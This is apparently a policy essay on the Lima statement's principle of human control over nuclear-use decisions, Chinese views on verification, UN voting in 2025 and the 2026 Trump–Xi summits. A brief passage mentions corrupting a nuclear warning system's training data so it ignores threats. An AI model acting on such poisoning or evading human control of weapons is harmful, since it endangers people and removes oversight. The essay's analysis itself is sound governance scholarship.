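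The same ambiguity affects a state's own launches. If software selected a target for a conventional missile and an officer fired it from a base that also holds nuclear missiles, the other side might mistake it for a nuclear launch. The Lima sentence would not apply, because nobody had decided to use a nuclear weapon. Jiang worries about similar confusion in command networks, where military traffic can run through civilian or dual-use equipment. He proposes that Beijing and Washington promise not to attack each other's AI systems in nuclear command, including by corrupting their data, and that they work out how to recognise and avoid shared equipment.

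The statement's largest gap is probably that it doesn't cover conventional strikes on nuclear forces. Chinese military scholars worried about such strikes years before the Lima statement. China Brief cites Zhang Yan of the National Defense University, who wrote in 2018 that precision conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. It also cites a 2021 article in the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, about drone swarms that could break through air defences and destroy launchers, command posts and warning systems. Its author feared "unilaterally assured destruction", in which only one side can still retaliate.

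Other Chinese experts think the danger is exaggerated, because drones with conventional explosives do little damage to hardened silos and lack the range to hunt mobile launchers through mountains or submarines across an ocean. That debate is unresolved, but the sentence has a legal and political gap either way. An autonomous swarm could attack nuclear launchers without breaching it, because no one would have decided to use a nuclear weapon. Chinese officials have reportedly reserved the right, in private, to answer such an attack with nuclear weapons. If the attacked state's leader ordered that reply, it would satisfy the sentence too. A machine's choice of target could therefore lead to nuclear war without either government breaching the principle they share.

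It is less clear whether the statement covers nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, because the human decision and the firing may be far apart. Xiao Junyong warns that once such a system makes an escalatory move, operators may have too little time to intervene. Jiang proposes starting with a promise not to deploy nuclear-armed uncrewed platforms in disputed areas, including the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then seeking a worldwide ban and eventually a treaty. Both ask for new rules, so neither seems to think the Lima statement already prohibits these weapons.

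Proposals from autumn 2026 address part of the problem. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* sets out parallel American and Chinese recommendations by Sisson and Jiang. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* described them in September. Sisson wants only humans to be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Cyberattacks are a sensible starting point, because the victim would struggle to tell whether an AI had malfunctioned or a human had ordered the attack. Neither proposal, as reported, covers a conventional missile strike on a launcher, which a human could order with AI choosing the target.

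### Too thin, or the right place to start

Before Biden and Xi met, American critics were already arguing that a bare principle of human control was not enough. On 12 November 2024, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warned that autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems both open new paths to nuclear escalation, and that the main existing initiatives did not deal with them adequately. The sentence the presidents endorsed in Lima four days later mentions neither. The Center for AI Policy welcomed it as an achievement but noted that it was not binding, that the two sides had yet to define autonomy, and that the other nuclear states were not part of it. In December, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, by the specialists Saltini and Pan (2024), began from the Lima sentence and, as its title indicates, asked for more.

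Chinese experts who reply focus on what should come first. Sun advises the two governments to promote and deepen their "existing principled consensus" before "rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". His reasons are that nuclear weapons are among the most sensitive subjects for either state, that neither is likely to be open about them soon, and that the two do not trust each other. Xiao Qian goes further, calling the rebuilding of basic trust "the only viable path forward", starting with less sensitive subjects such as principles for AI safety and the exchange of good practice. Xiao Qian also quotes Sisson's concession that there is no accepted method for estimating how likely any kind of AI-driven military crisis is. On that view, detailed rules written now might guard against the wrong failures.

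The argument for agreeing on the principle first has some merit. A principle is easy to accept, and it gives officials on both sides a text to cite when a colleague proposes something reckless. It also establishes that the subject is a legitimate one for two rivals to discuss. But the argument includes no indication of when the principle has been deepened enough to start on the details. Without one, talks can stall at the principle, and a government that preferred vagueness could use the argument indefinitely.

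Jiang is closer to the critics, and he has as much claim as Sun to represent Chinese expert opinion. He concedes that his own list of measures falls "far short" of credible and verifiable assurances, and he wants fail-safe reviews, backup systems and kill switches in addition to humans in the loop. In September he asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use identical language to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. The European researchers Su and Chernavskikh had asked for much the same thing in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). They wanted work on the precise level of human control required, and clear limits on how much AI, and what type, may be used in nuclear systems.

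Sun's proposal to examine the decision step by step also resembles what the critics want. They disagree mainly about who should do the work. Sun would leave it to scholars and retired officers until official talks are possible, while the critics want governments to take it up. The Straits Times found no official endorsement of the Sisson–Jiang proposals on either side, so for now the work remains with scholars and retired officers.

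The strongest reason for delay is that definitions would require each side to reveal how its command system works, but this applies less widely than Sun implies. Two governments could agree that an officer must be able to see satellite and radar data separately, or that a leader must always be shown the option of waiting, without disclosing where their radars are. Such rules would describe a procedure, much as the Lima sentence does, but in more detail. Verifying that the other side follows it would be much harder.

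## Why no verification or detailed rules followed in 2025

To turn the Lima sentence into rules, the two governments would have had to agree on what "human control" means. A leader who approves a machine's recommendation within three minutes has control under some definitions but not others. The officers and engineers who run warning and command systems would have had to meet, because diplomats could hardly settle the definition without them. Each government would then have had to disclose how its own procedures work and give the other a way to check them. The two governments did none of this in the year after Lima.

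### No talks in which to write rules

The official dialogue on AI lapsed after Trump took office in January 2025. Sullivan writes that the Geneva meeting of May 2024 produced no significant results, although the delegations identified areas of risk that needed more work. Those areas would have given a second meeting the start of an agenda. In January 2026 Sullivan was still urging the two countries to "get started" on direct talks between governments, and argued that unofficial meetings could not replace them.

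Neither government appears to have given a public reason for the lapse, but Washington's attitude to AI diplomacy had clearly changed. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted for a United Nations resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. The American delegation objected that the 2025 text might lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, quote another American claim, that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". A bilateral agreement with Beijing would not have raised either objection. But Klare connects them to Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI, and a government with that aim has little reason to seek limits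 on its own systems in any forum.

Little happened in other channels either. Beijing put off arms control consultations in July 2024, and in November 2025 an American delegate told the UN that China had still not engaged in meaningful arms control. The summits on responsible military AI had produced the Seoul document, but according to SIPRI, the organisers postponed the third one.

Sanctions were an older obstacle to contact between the two militaries. According to the Brookings essay, the United States sanctioned the Chinese military's Equipment Development Department and its leaders in September 2018 for buying Russian weapons, and the sanctions included visa bans. The essay describes the department as an important source of knowledge and people for talks on strategic stability, a situation in which neither side has much incentive to strike first or race for more weapons. It is unclear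 whether the bans kept anyone away in 2025, but a discussion of how software filters missile warnings would need people from organisations like this one, and a foreign ministry official could not easily replace them.

### The Chinese case against compulsory openness

Even if talks had resumed, China would have brought long-standing arguments against disclosure. The oldest is that secrecy protects a small arsenal. According to the Brookings essay, after China acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s, it kept so few that they might not have survived a first strike. It therefore relied on "quantitative ambiguity", refusing to disclose the number so that no attacker could be confident of destroying them all.

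In an example with invented numbers, an attacker has located 18 Chinese launchers and can destroy them all. If it knows that China has 20, it can expect two missiles in reply and may trust its missile defences to stop them. If it knows only that China has between 20 and 40, it must prepare for as many as 22, even if China has built no more than 20.

The essay concedes that ambiguity was no longer enough once American detection improved, and that China then turned to mobile launchers and submarines. The argument for ambiguity is weaker still for an arsenal that outsiders estimate at about 620 warheads. It also concerns the number and location of weapons, and a rule that an officer must be able to reject a software alert would reveal neither. However, a Chinese official could extend the argument to command systems. China's leaders need to reach their launch units after an attack, so an enemy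 that knew how orders travelled could try to cut the link instead of hunting for the missiles. This extension is inferred from the essay's logic, but it is probably the best Chinese reason for keeping the details of nuclear command secret.

Chinese diplomats also argue that each country should choose what to disclose, and that intentions matter more than numbers. China's delegate made part of this argument on 30 October 2025 in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, while speaking about a Japanese draft resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the delegate objected to "uniform standards" of nuclear transparency because states differ in the size of their forces, their policies and their security environment. The delegate said measures should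 be voluntary and suit national conditions.

The delegate also said that the states with the largest arsenals should make substantial cuts first, to create the conditions for other nuclear states to join. The Japanese draft referred to "three states with the largest nuclear arsenals", evidently the United States, Russia and China. The Chinese delegate said that the phrase was new and would help a nuclear superpower avoid its own duty to disarm. South Africa, which is not a nuclear power, was also uneasy about wording that seemed to bring a third country into what had been a two-country negotiation. The General Assembly later adopted the text by 147 votes to 5, with China voting against.

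China's demand that others go first makes some sense for reductions, since the United States has roughly eight times as many warheads, but it suits human control poorly. A country with 600 warheads can start a nuclear war through a false alarm just as a country with 5,000 can, and would need the same safeguards. Beijing seems to have accepted this in Lima, where the statement applied equally to both countries and China did not ask the United States to act first.

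A fourth argument is that making nuclear war less likely may make lesser conflicts more likely. The Brookings essay describes the American version, known as the stability-instability paradox, in which some Americans fear that Beijing would feel freer to use conventional force if Washington accepted China's ability to retaliate. Conversely, if the two countries agreed on rules that made an accidental nuclear exchange less likely, American commanders might feel freer to put pressure on China around Taiwan or in the South China Sea. This may be part of the Chinese scepticism that Sullivan describes, though he does not spell it out. Applied consistently, the argument would rule out almost any measure to reduce nuclear risk. Beijing does not go that far, since it notified Washington before its long-range missile test in September 2024.

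The essay also criticises Washington for wanting to discuss strategic stability while building systems that undermine it. Its main example from 2025 is Golden Dome, the missile defence system that the Trump administration announced that year. Guo Xiaobing of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations noted that Washington had for the first time publicly aimed such a system at peer or near-peer competitors. One Chinese explanation for the contradiction is that the American experts who attend dialogues sincerely favour stability but can't stop their government from abandoning it. A Chinese official who believed that would see little point in negotiating detailed rules with them.

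### Earlier exchanges that ended badly

Chinese experts also remember being open and getting little in return. According to the Brookings essay, China invited American nuclear scientists to its weapons laboratory and test site in the early 1990s and demonstrated the facilities to them. The Americans had indicated that they would host Chinese scientists at the Nevada test site in return, but then refused. By the essay's account, this left Chinese organisers constantly worried that Washington would obstruct reciprocity again.

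In the mid-1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories began an official technical exchange. It ended after the 1999 Cox Report, in which a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Scientists tried to revive the exchange under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. By one account, they failed because the American side would not acknowledge that the earlier contacts had benefited both countries. A separate series of conferences in Monterey, California, ran from 1998 to 2016, but the Bush administration asked the organisers to take strategic stability off the agenda.

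This history gives only one side. It does not examine whether the espionage accusations had any basis, and Americans who believed them had a serious reason to end visits between laboratories. It also omits that China put off official consultations in 2024. Still, the episodes help explain why an offer of mutual inspection might sound to Beijing like a request that China go first. They also show that China's secrecy about nuclear weapons has not been absolute, since it showed foreigners its laboratory and test site when its arsenal was much smaller and, by its own argument, more dependent on concealment.

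A difference in method may have slowed detailed work as well. The essay distinguishes two Chinese schools of thought on strategic stability. Technical experts and some military scholars define it narrowly, much as American arms controllers do. The other school, which the author associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University, treats stability as a product of the whole relationship between two countries, with nuclear weapons as only one factor. The author says this second view has wide influence among foreign policy practitioners and may explain why dialogues with Chinese experts often include general topics. A Chinese diplomat trained in this view might see a rule about sensor displays as a detail that can wait until relations improve, while an American counterpart might propose the rule because relations are bad.

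### Pledges without checks: 1998 and 2022

Beijing has nevertheless accepted nuclear promises that nobody can check. On 27 June 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced in Beijing that their countries would not target the strategic nuclear weapons under their control at each other. In their January 2022 statement against nuclear war, the leaders of the five NPT nuclear powers repeated that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at one another or at any other state.

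Neither pledge came with inspections. A missile's target is data in a computer, which no satellite can photograph and a crew can replace in minutes. If both sides kept the promise, a missile launched by accident would be less likely to hit a city, but each side had to take the other's word.

Like these two pledges, the Lima sentence states an intention, applies equally to every government that makes it, and doesn't require anyone to disclose numbers or allow inspections. All three are consistent with China's arguments about transparency, so the Lima sentence did not show that China had become more willing to accept verification.

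The aftermath of the 1998 non-targeting pledge was also similar. The Cox Report appeared within a year, and the laboratories stopped meeting. The pledge remained in force on paper, but the two governments lost the contacts through which they might have built on it. Such a pledge can easily last through a bad period because it requires no meetings, and the leaders could repeat the idea in 2022. For the same reason, the fact that the Lima sentence lasted through 2025 is weak evidence that cooperation continued.

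### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Sullivan argues that agreements on AI are harder to check than agreements on weapons, because missiles and warheads have detectable signatures and algorithms do not. An inspector can count silos and a satellite can see a submarine in port, but a copy of a program takes up no visible space. Even an inspector who has the program may not be able to tell everything it can do.

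A ban on nuclear tests is easier to verify than human control of launches, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and a worldwide network of monitoring stations exists to detect it. The British delegate told the First Committee that the United Kingdom hosts 13 of the network's facilities. India keeps a voluntary moratorium on testing, and other countries would very probably notice if it resumed. By contrast, no instrument could detect that a government had let a computer program authorise a launch, at least before the missile was launched.

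Sullivan's argument is about AI in general, and parts of it apply less to nuclear command. He notes that one model can serve both science and war, and that competing private companies build most American AI. A command system belongs to a government and has one purpose, so its boundaries are clearer, but its secrecy more than offsets that advantage.

An inspector who examined a warning program closely enough to judge whether officers could overrule it would also learn which signals it treats as false alarms. An enemy with that knowledge could disguise an attack as a false alarm. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that someone who corrupted such a system's training data could make it ignore specific threats, and that the corruption might stay hidden until a crisis. Showing an adversary the training data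 would help it find the weak points. Washington and Beijing therefore have the same sound reason to refuse the most informative inspections.

Even full access to the code would not show whether a human controls a decision, because that depends on what people do under pressure. The code may let officers reject an alert, but in practice they may never do so. Inspectors would also have to return regularly, since engineers could install a different version the day after a visit.

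Weaker checks are possible. One government could invite the other's officers to watch an exercise in which staff receive and reject a false alert, on equipment that contains no real data. The host could script the whole exercise, so it would prove little about a real crisis. But the host would at least need to have a procedure for rejecting false alerts and train people in it. The Chinese demonstrations for American scientists in the early 1990s are a rough precedent, but neither government is known to have proposed anything similar for AI in 2025.

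### What Beijing wrote and how it voted in 2025

Without waiting for Washington, Beijing could have built on the Lima sentence in 2025 through a submission to the UN on military AI, a white paper on arms control, or a General Assembly vote on AI in nuclear command.

China's submission, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件* (roughly "Document submitted by China under General Assembly resolution 79/239 on the opportunities and challenges of military AI"), answered a request for member states' views. In it, the government promotes "people-centred military AI". It says humans must always bear final responsibility and must control "relevant weapon systems" (相关武器系统), the phrase it used in 2021. The document does not mention nuclear weapons, the Lima statement or verification. It refers readers to the 2021 paper but does not repeat that paper's demand that people be able to suspend a weapon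 at any time.

Most of the practical proposals in the submission are for governments to carry out at home. China recommends assessing and testing risks, managing them by category and level, improving training, and passing domestic laws that suit each country's conditions. Internationally, it recommends dialogue, policy coordination and help with building capacity. A country could adopt all of this without showing anything to another government.

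The November 2025 white paper also used the same older, vaguer phrase instead of the Lima wording. Neither document contradicts Lima, but both covered subjects on which the Lima sentence was China's most specific commitment.

The UN General Assembly did repeat the Lima wording, on Mexico's initiative, in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025. A preambular paragraph notes the affirmation by China and the United States on 16 November 2024 to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and encourages other states to make similar explicit declarations. The next paragraph attributes the longer formula about "informing and executing" decisions only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States wrote it with them in 2022.

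The resolution's operative paragraphs go well beyond the Lima statement. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including warning and transmission as well as the decision itself. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use. It also asked them to inform relevant forums about their measures, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", and called for work on common understandings and confidence-building measures. The resolution provides for no inspections and creates no new body. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not deal with the specific problems of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

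China abstained on the General Assembly resolution that quoted the Biden–Xi sentence on human control, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom among the nine. The United States voted against it after spending more than a year persuading China to accept the sentence. The three Western powers explained that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, so their vote was not a rejection of human control.

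China's own explanation is harder to establish. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists China among the states that explained their vote on the draft. RSIS reports only that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear states, but those states gave different reasons from one another. Russia thought the discussion premature and wanted it held mainly among nuclear powers, while the three Western nuclear states wanted more about the benefits of AI. If China shared Russia's view, it was making an exception to its usual preference for the UN as the main forum for AI rules. If it shared the Western view, it agreed with the Chinese scholars who expect AI to make early warning more reliable.

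One small sign that Beijing did not mind being quoted in the nuclear AI resolution is that the paragraph on Lima passed without a separate vote. States can ask for separate votes on paragraphs they dislike, as China did that autumn on the Japanese draft. Reaching Critical Will records separate votes on only two paragraphs of the nuclear AI resolution, one about the technical flaws of AI and the other about returning to the subject in 2026.

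China's other votes that autumn suggest that it distinguishes talking from making rules:

- It was not among the five opponents or the five abstainers on the broader resolution on military AI, which set up informal discussions in Geneva in 2026.
- It abstained on a resolution about autonomous weapons that looked ahead to negotiations.
- It voted against the Japanese text, which dealt with nuclear transparency and future limits on the largest arsenals.

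The comparison rests on a few votes from one session, and each text contained other matters that could have decided the vote.

China does not seem to object to studying verification as such. The First Committee approved a group of scientific experts on verifying nuclear disarmament with only two votes against, and the United States and Russia both announced that they were voting no, so China did not oppose it. The group will not meet before 2027, and its subject is the dismantling of weapons, which Beijing would have the United States and Russia do first.

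### Is a promise that nobody can check worth anything?

One objection is that such a promise restrains only a government that would have behaved well anyway. During the First Committee debate, India's delegate said that a moratorium on producing material for nuclear weapons is "voluntary, reversible, and not verifiable", whereas a treaty can be verified. Russia's criticism of the Mexican draft applies even more directly to the Lima statement. Its delegate argued that states have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment on the subject will be speculative and open to many interpretations. The delegate was defending a vote against the resolution, but Chinese and American supporters of the Lima statement have also asked for these definitions.

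Sullivan, who values the sentence mainly as proof that the two sides can agree, points out that Cold War arms control also took years to develop testing schemes and verification protocols. The comparison is fair on timing, but Cold War negotiators kept meeting, while the Chinese and American officials responsible for AI did not meet in 2025. If the sentence was meant to start talks, the lack of talks that year counts against it.

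Another reply is that cheating would bring little benefit. A machine that launches missiles automatically deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that built one for deterrence would want to reveal it. A leader might still want a secret one to ensure revenge if he were killed, but China's leadership has shown no sign of wanting to share control of its weapons. The promise is therefore fairly believable without inspection. The same reasoning does not apply to warning software, which is useful even when secret.

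Voting at the UN provides some indirect evidence that governments care about unenforceable texts. RSIS argues that the nuclear powers resisted resolution 80/23 because even a non-binding text can create expectations about their conduct. France and the United Kingdom opposed the resolution even though it cited their own policy with approval. They would have had less reason to oppose it if they thought such texts harmless. China's abstention fits this explanation less well, since a government worried about new expectations could have voted no.

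## What Beijing repeated, widened or dropped at the 2026 summits

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The Chinese account of their only 2025 meeting, in Busan on 30 October, had mentioned AI in part of a sentence, as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation. By the autumn of 2026 AI was a main subject of their talks, and Xi was publicly asking for it to stay under human control. His wording resembled the Lima statement but applied to AI as a technology, whereas he and Biden had spoken in Lima only of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

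### Beijing in May: "constructive strategic stability"

Trump's state visit of 13 to 15 May, the first by an American president in nine years, produced a new label for the relationship and an agreement to start a dialogue on AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity".

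To an arms controller, "strategic stability" suggests nuclear weapons, but Xi uses the phrase much more loosely. In Washington in September, he described it as a relationship with cooperation as its mainstay, competition within limits, differences under control and peace in prospect. None of these four parts concerns weapons. This is the broader of the two Chinese views of strategic stability.

Outside analysts did not connect the label with nuclear risk either. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) described it as an attempt to prolong the trade-war truce, head off new tariffs and export controls, and get Washington to restrain Taiwan. To Vima (2026), a Greek newspaper, reported that the White House presented the talks as a businesslike trade reset, while Beijing presented them as the start of a multiyear framework. In its view, Xi wanted a more predictable Trump for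 the rest of his term.

In Shenzhen in November, Xi said that he and Trump had given the label a new meaning, based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (尊重、公平、对等). Beijing seems to have kept the two American words from May and added "respect" in front of them. The two governments evidently revisited this phrase between summits, but there is no sign that they revisited the Lima sentence.

Analysts cautiously welcomed the AI dialogue. Fudan University researchers thought the visit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, specialists discussed the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels.

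The use of nuclear weapons seems to have played little part in the talks. As To Vima summarised it, the White House account mentioned nuclear weapons only to say that both presidents agreed Iran can never have one. Writing that month, Jiang was still asking the two leaders to reaffirm the Lima statement.

China's diplomats meanwhile kept to the wording of 2021. In Geneva in June, nineteen months after Lima, Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, said that relevant weapon systems must stay under human control. Shen's post covers nuclear as well as conventional arms, but his wording was no more specific than in 2021.

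### Washington in September: Xi asks for control and Trump resists

Xi went to the White House on 24 September. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had earlier posted on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. It added that the two leaders had never before jointly addressed Silicon Valley executives' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

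According to American accounts, the Chinese side dismissed worries about human control of AI at the Geneva talks in May 2024. In 2026, the Chinese president raised the issue at the White House, and the American president was reluctant.

According to Xinhua's more detailed account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, and work together against its abuse. He also said they should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, which is probably a complaint about export controls. He then called for keeping AI under human control so that it serves human progress.

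The Chinese word for "control" in that last remark is 管控, which combines managing and controlling. The Lima readout used the plainer 控制, and Xinhua returned to it for the Shenzhen meeting in November, so the variation probably means little. The change in what is to be controlled matters more. Xi's call closely follows his 2023 initiative on AI governance. A civilian regulator could carry it out by testing models before release, without any action by China's nuclear command.

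Beijing widened its position in one respect. Xi's remarks in September 2026 centred on AI risk, which the main Chinese readout from Lima had left out.

### A channel for incidents

Two days later the governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, which was to lead to a memorandum, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

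Both measures could affect the steps before a decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither is about the decision itself. If China's warning software mistook a satellite launch for an attack, and officers caught the error after some units had raised their alert level, American satellites might notice the movement. A quick Chinese message explaining it would be valuable, but it is unclear whether that message should go through the AI channel or the military one. The AI channel seems designed for another kind of event. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has spoken for the administration on the dialogue, described it as a way for either side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what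 would happen after an alert.

A military channel would suit the false alarm better. But an honest message would reveal that the warning system had failed and roughly how, and Beijing has always protected such information. It could still say only that no attack was under way.

### The quarrel over "super intelligence"

The White House said after the September summit that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS reported. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing the older term, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of that date presented the change as the start of a new era. Beijing politely declined to adopt the new term. Its statement on the summit, as Reuters reported it, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said that China valued Washington's use of the new term.

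In Xinhua's readouts, too, Xi uses 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI. Trump also uses it in the September readout, but in the November one he says 超级智能 ("super intelligence"). Trump nonetheless told reporters on 20 November that Xi liked the new name too, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a National Public Radio report carried by KJZZ.

Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, but most people understand it as a machine that outperforms humans at nearly everything. If the two governments ever wrote a rule on super intelligence, an official could argue that it doesn't cover a program that merges radar and satellite readings. The Lima sentence avoids this problem because it calls for human control without naming a technology that might replace it.

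### Shenzhen: what each side said

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November while attending the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the safety risks of AI, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He did not mention weapons or military use in connection with AI. In the same text, Trump lists super intelligence, after farm products and energy, among the fields for more cooperation.

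The next day Bessent gave CNBC a much more specific account, which Reuters reported and Singapore's Straits Times carried as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. Rediff (2026), an Indian news site, printed his claim next to Xinhua's general line without reconciling them.

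Trump's descriptions were vaguer than Bessent's. On the day of the meeting he told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to set some limits, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 reported the exchange in 張 (2026), *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大* (roughly "Trump: APEC trip was highly significant"). At the White House the next day, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ noted that nobody had announced what these would contain or when the governments would negotiate them.

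Trump described limits still to be worked out, while his Treasury secretary described an agreement already reached on one point. Both could be right if Xi and Trump had agreed in conversation on human involvement and left everything else for later. But if both governments had settled the principle in advance, it would probably have appeared in the Chinese text, as the nuclear sentence did in 2024.

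Xi probably said something like what Bessent described, but it is much less likely that the two sides agreed on wording. Xi could easily have agreed that humans should take part in military decisions, because China has asked for human control of relevant weapon systems since 2021. Xinhua's readout does not include such a remark, but he may still have made it, since the main Lima readout left out a line on military AI that Beijing published a few hours later. However, the White House had already announced a Chinese agreement in September, on the name of the technology, that Beijing described quite differently. Bessent was also speaking on a business channel, mostly about chips, and he was defending the trip.

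### The Shenzhen accounts beside the Lima ones

In Lima the two governments published the same words on nuclear weapons, though they disagreed about what else to report. Only the American account of the Shenzhen meeting includes the point about military AI. The table shows what each account covers.

| Account | What it covers | Role for humans | Whose position | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
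| Lima 2024, both governments | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Control | Both presidents | Named |
| Washington 2026, Xinhua | AI technology | Control (管控) | Xi | Not mentioned |
| Shenzhen 2026, Xinhua | AI | Control, "always" | Xi | Not mentioned |
| Shenzhen 2026, Bessent | Military decisions and major military actions | Involvement | Both presidents, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |

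The fourth column shows that the nuclear clause has lost status on the Chinese side. In 2024 Xinhua reported it as a joint view, but both 2026 readouts present human control as something Xi urged on Trump. The joint part of the Shenzhen readout includes an agreement to draw up an action plan for constructive strategic stability, but gives no details.

Bessent's version is much broader than the Lima sentence, because a nuclear strike is only one kind of major military action. It is also weaker, because it calls for a person to be involved in the decision rather than to control it, as in the Lima sentence, and that person need not be the national leader. Bessent's phrase "military decisions that SI makes" describes the machine as making the decision and a person as taking part.

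He also described the agreement differently to CNBC, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That rule is weaker than a ban on autonomous action. If an officer sent 200 armed drones to search a mountain region for missile launchers for six hours, and software chose every target, the operation would satisfy the weaker rule because a human was involved in the launch. It would probably violate the ban, because the drones would act alone once they were in the air. The launchers might carry nuclear missiles, so this is one of the dangerous cases that the Lima sentence does not cover. The ban, if Beijing accepted it, would be the first commitment between the two countries to cover that case. Nobody has explained which rule the presidents had in mind, or what "major" means.

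Udinmwen (2026) noted in a TechRadar article of 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work.

### A declaration on nuclear war without AI

Nuclear weapons did come up in Shenzhen at a separate meeting the same afternoon, when Xi and Trump met Vladimir Putin. It was the first time the leaders of the three countries had met as a group. They issued a short joint declaration with four points, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. In the last, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

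Unlike the Lima statement, the declaration is a single published text in the name of all the leaders. But it does not mention AI, human control or command systems. It also omits the non-targeting pledge, which was in the January 2022 statement by the five nuclear powers. The Lima sentence had linked AI governance and nuclear use, but in Shenzhen Beijing discussed AI and nuclear weapons in separate texts, neither of which mentioned the other subject.

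Before the three-way meeting, Trump talked of reducing the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Xi talked of preventing nuclear war, keeping to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and maintaining "global strategic stability", here in the arms-control sense. The declaration addresses nuclear risk but not the number of weapons, so it is closer to Xi's remarks than to Trump's.

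Chinese-language commentators noticed the omission and approved of it. A commentary in Hong Kong's HK01 argued that the drafters had deliberately left out the three-way disarmament that Washington had been pressing for. It said this respected China's position as much the smallest of the three nuclear powers and still addressed American worries about miscalculation. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Communist Party-owned Global Times, carried the argument that the gap in arsenals made three-way negotiations "neither fair nor realistic" for now. Trump seemed almost as doubtful, telling Reuters that he liked the idea of limiting nuclear weapons by joint agreement but would find it very hard to negotiate, as 張 reported.

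Human control would have suited a text about risk better than disarmament, since it requires no cuts and applies equally to large and small arsenals. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, a Shanghai report, shows Xi raising a related subject. He urges the three countries to build mechanisms for preventing and managing crises, and warns that mistrust could turn minor friction into major conflict. There is no evidence that anyone proposed adding the Lima sentence. Russia would probably have objected, as it had to similar language before.

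### Absorbed or dropped

The broader principles arguably include the Lima principle. If AI must always stay under human control, so must AI in a nuclear command system, and a Chinese diplomat could reasonably say that Xi has extended the principle to all AI.

The argument fails in two kinds of case. A rule about AI does not cover an automatic launch device that contains no AI, although the Lima sentence, read literally, counts against such a device. And warning software that its operators can inspect, correct and switch off is under human control, even if the leader who relies on it has almost no time to question its warnings. People can therefore control the software without controlling the decision to use nuclear weapons, which only the Lima sentence addresses.

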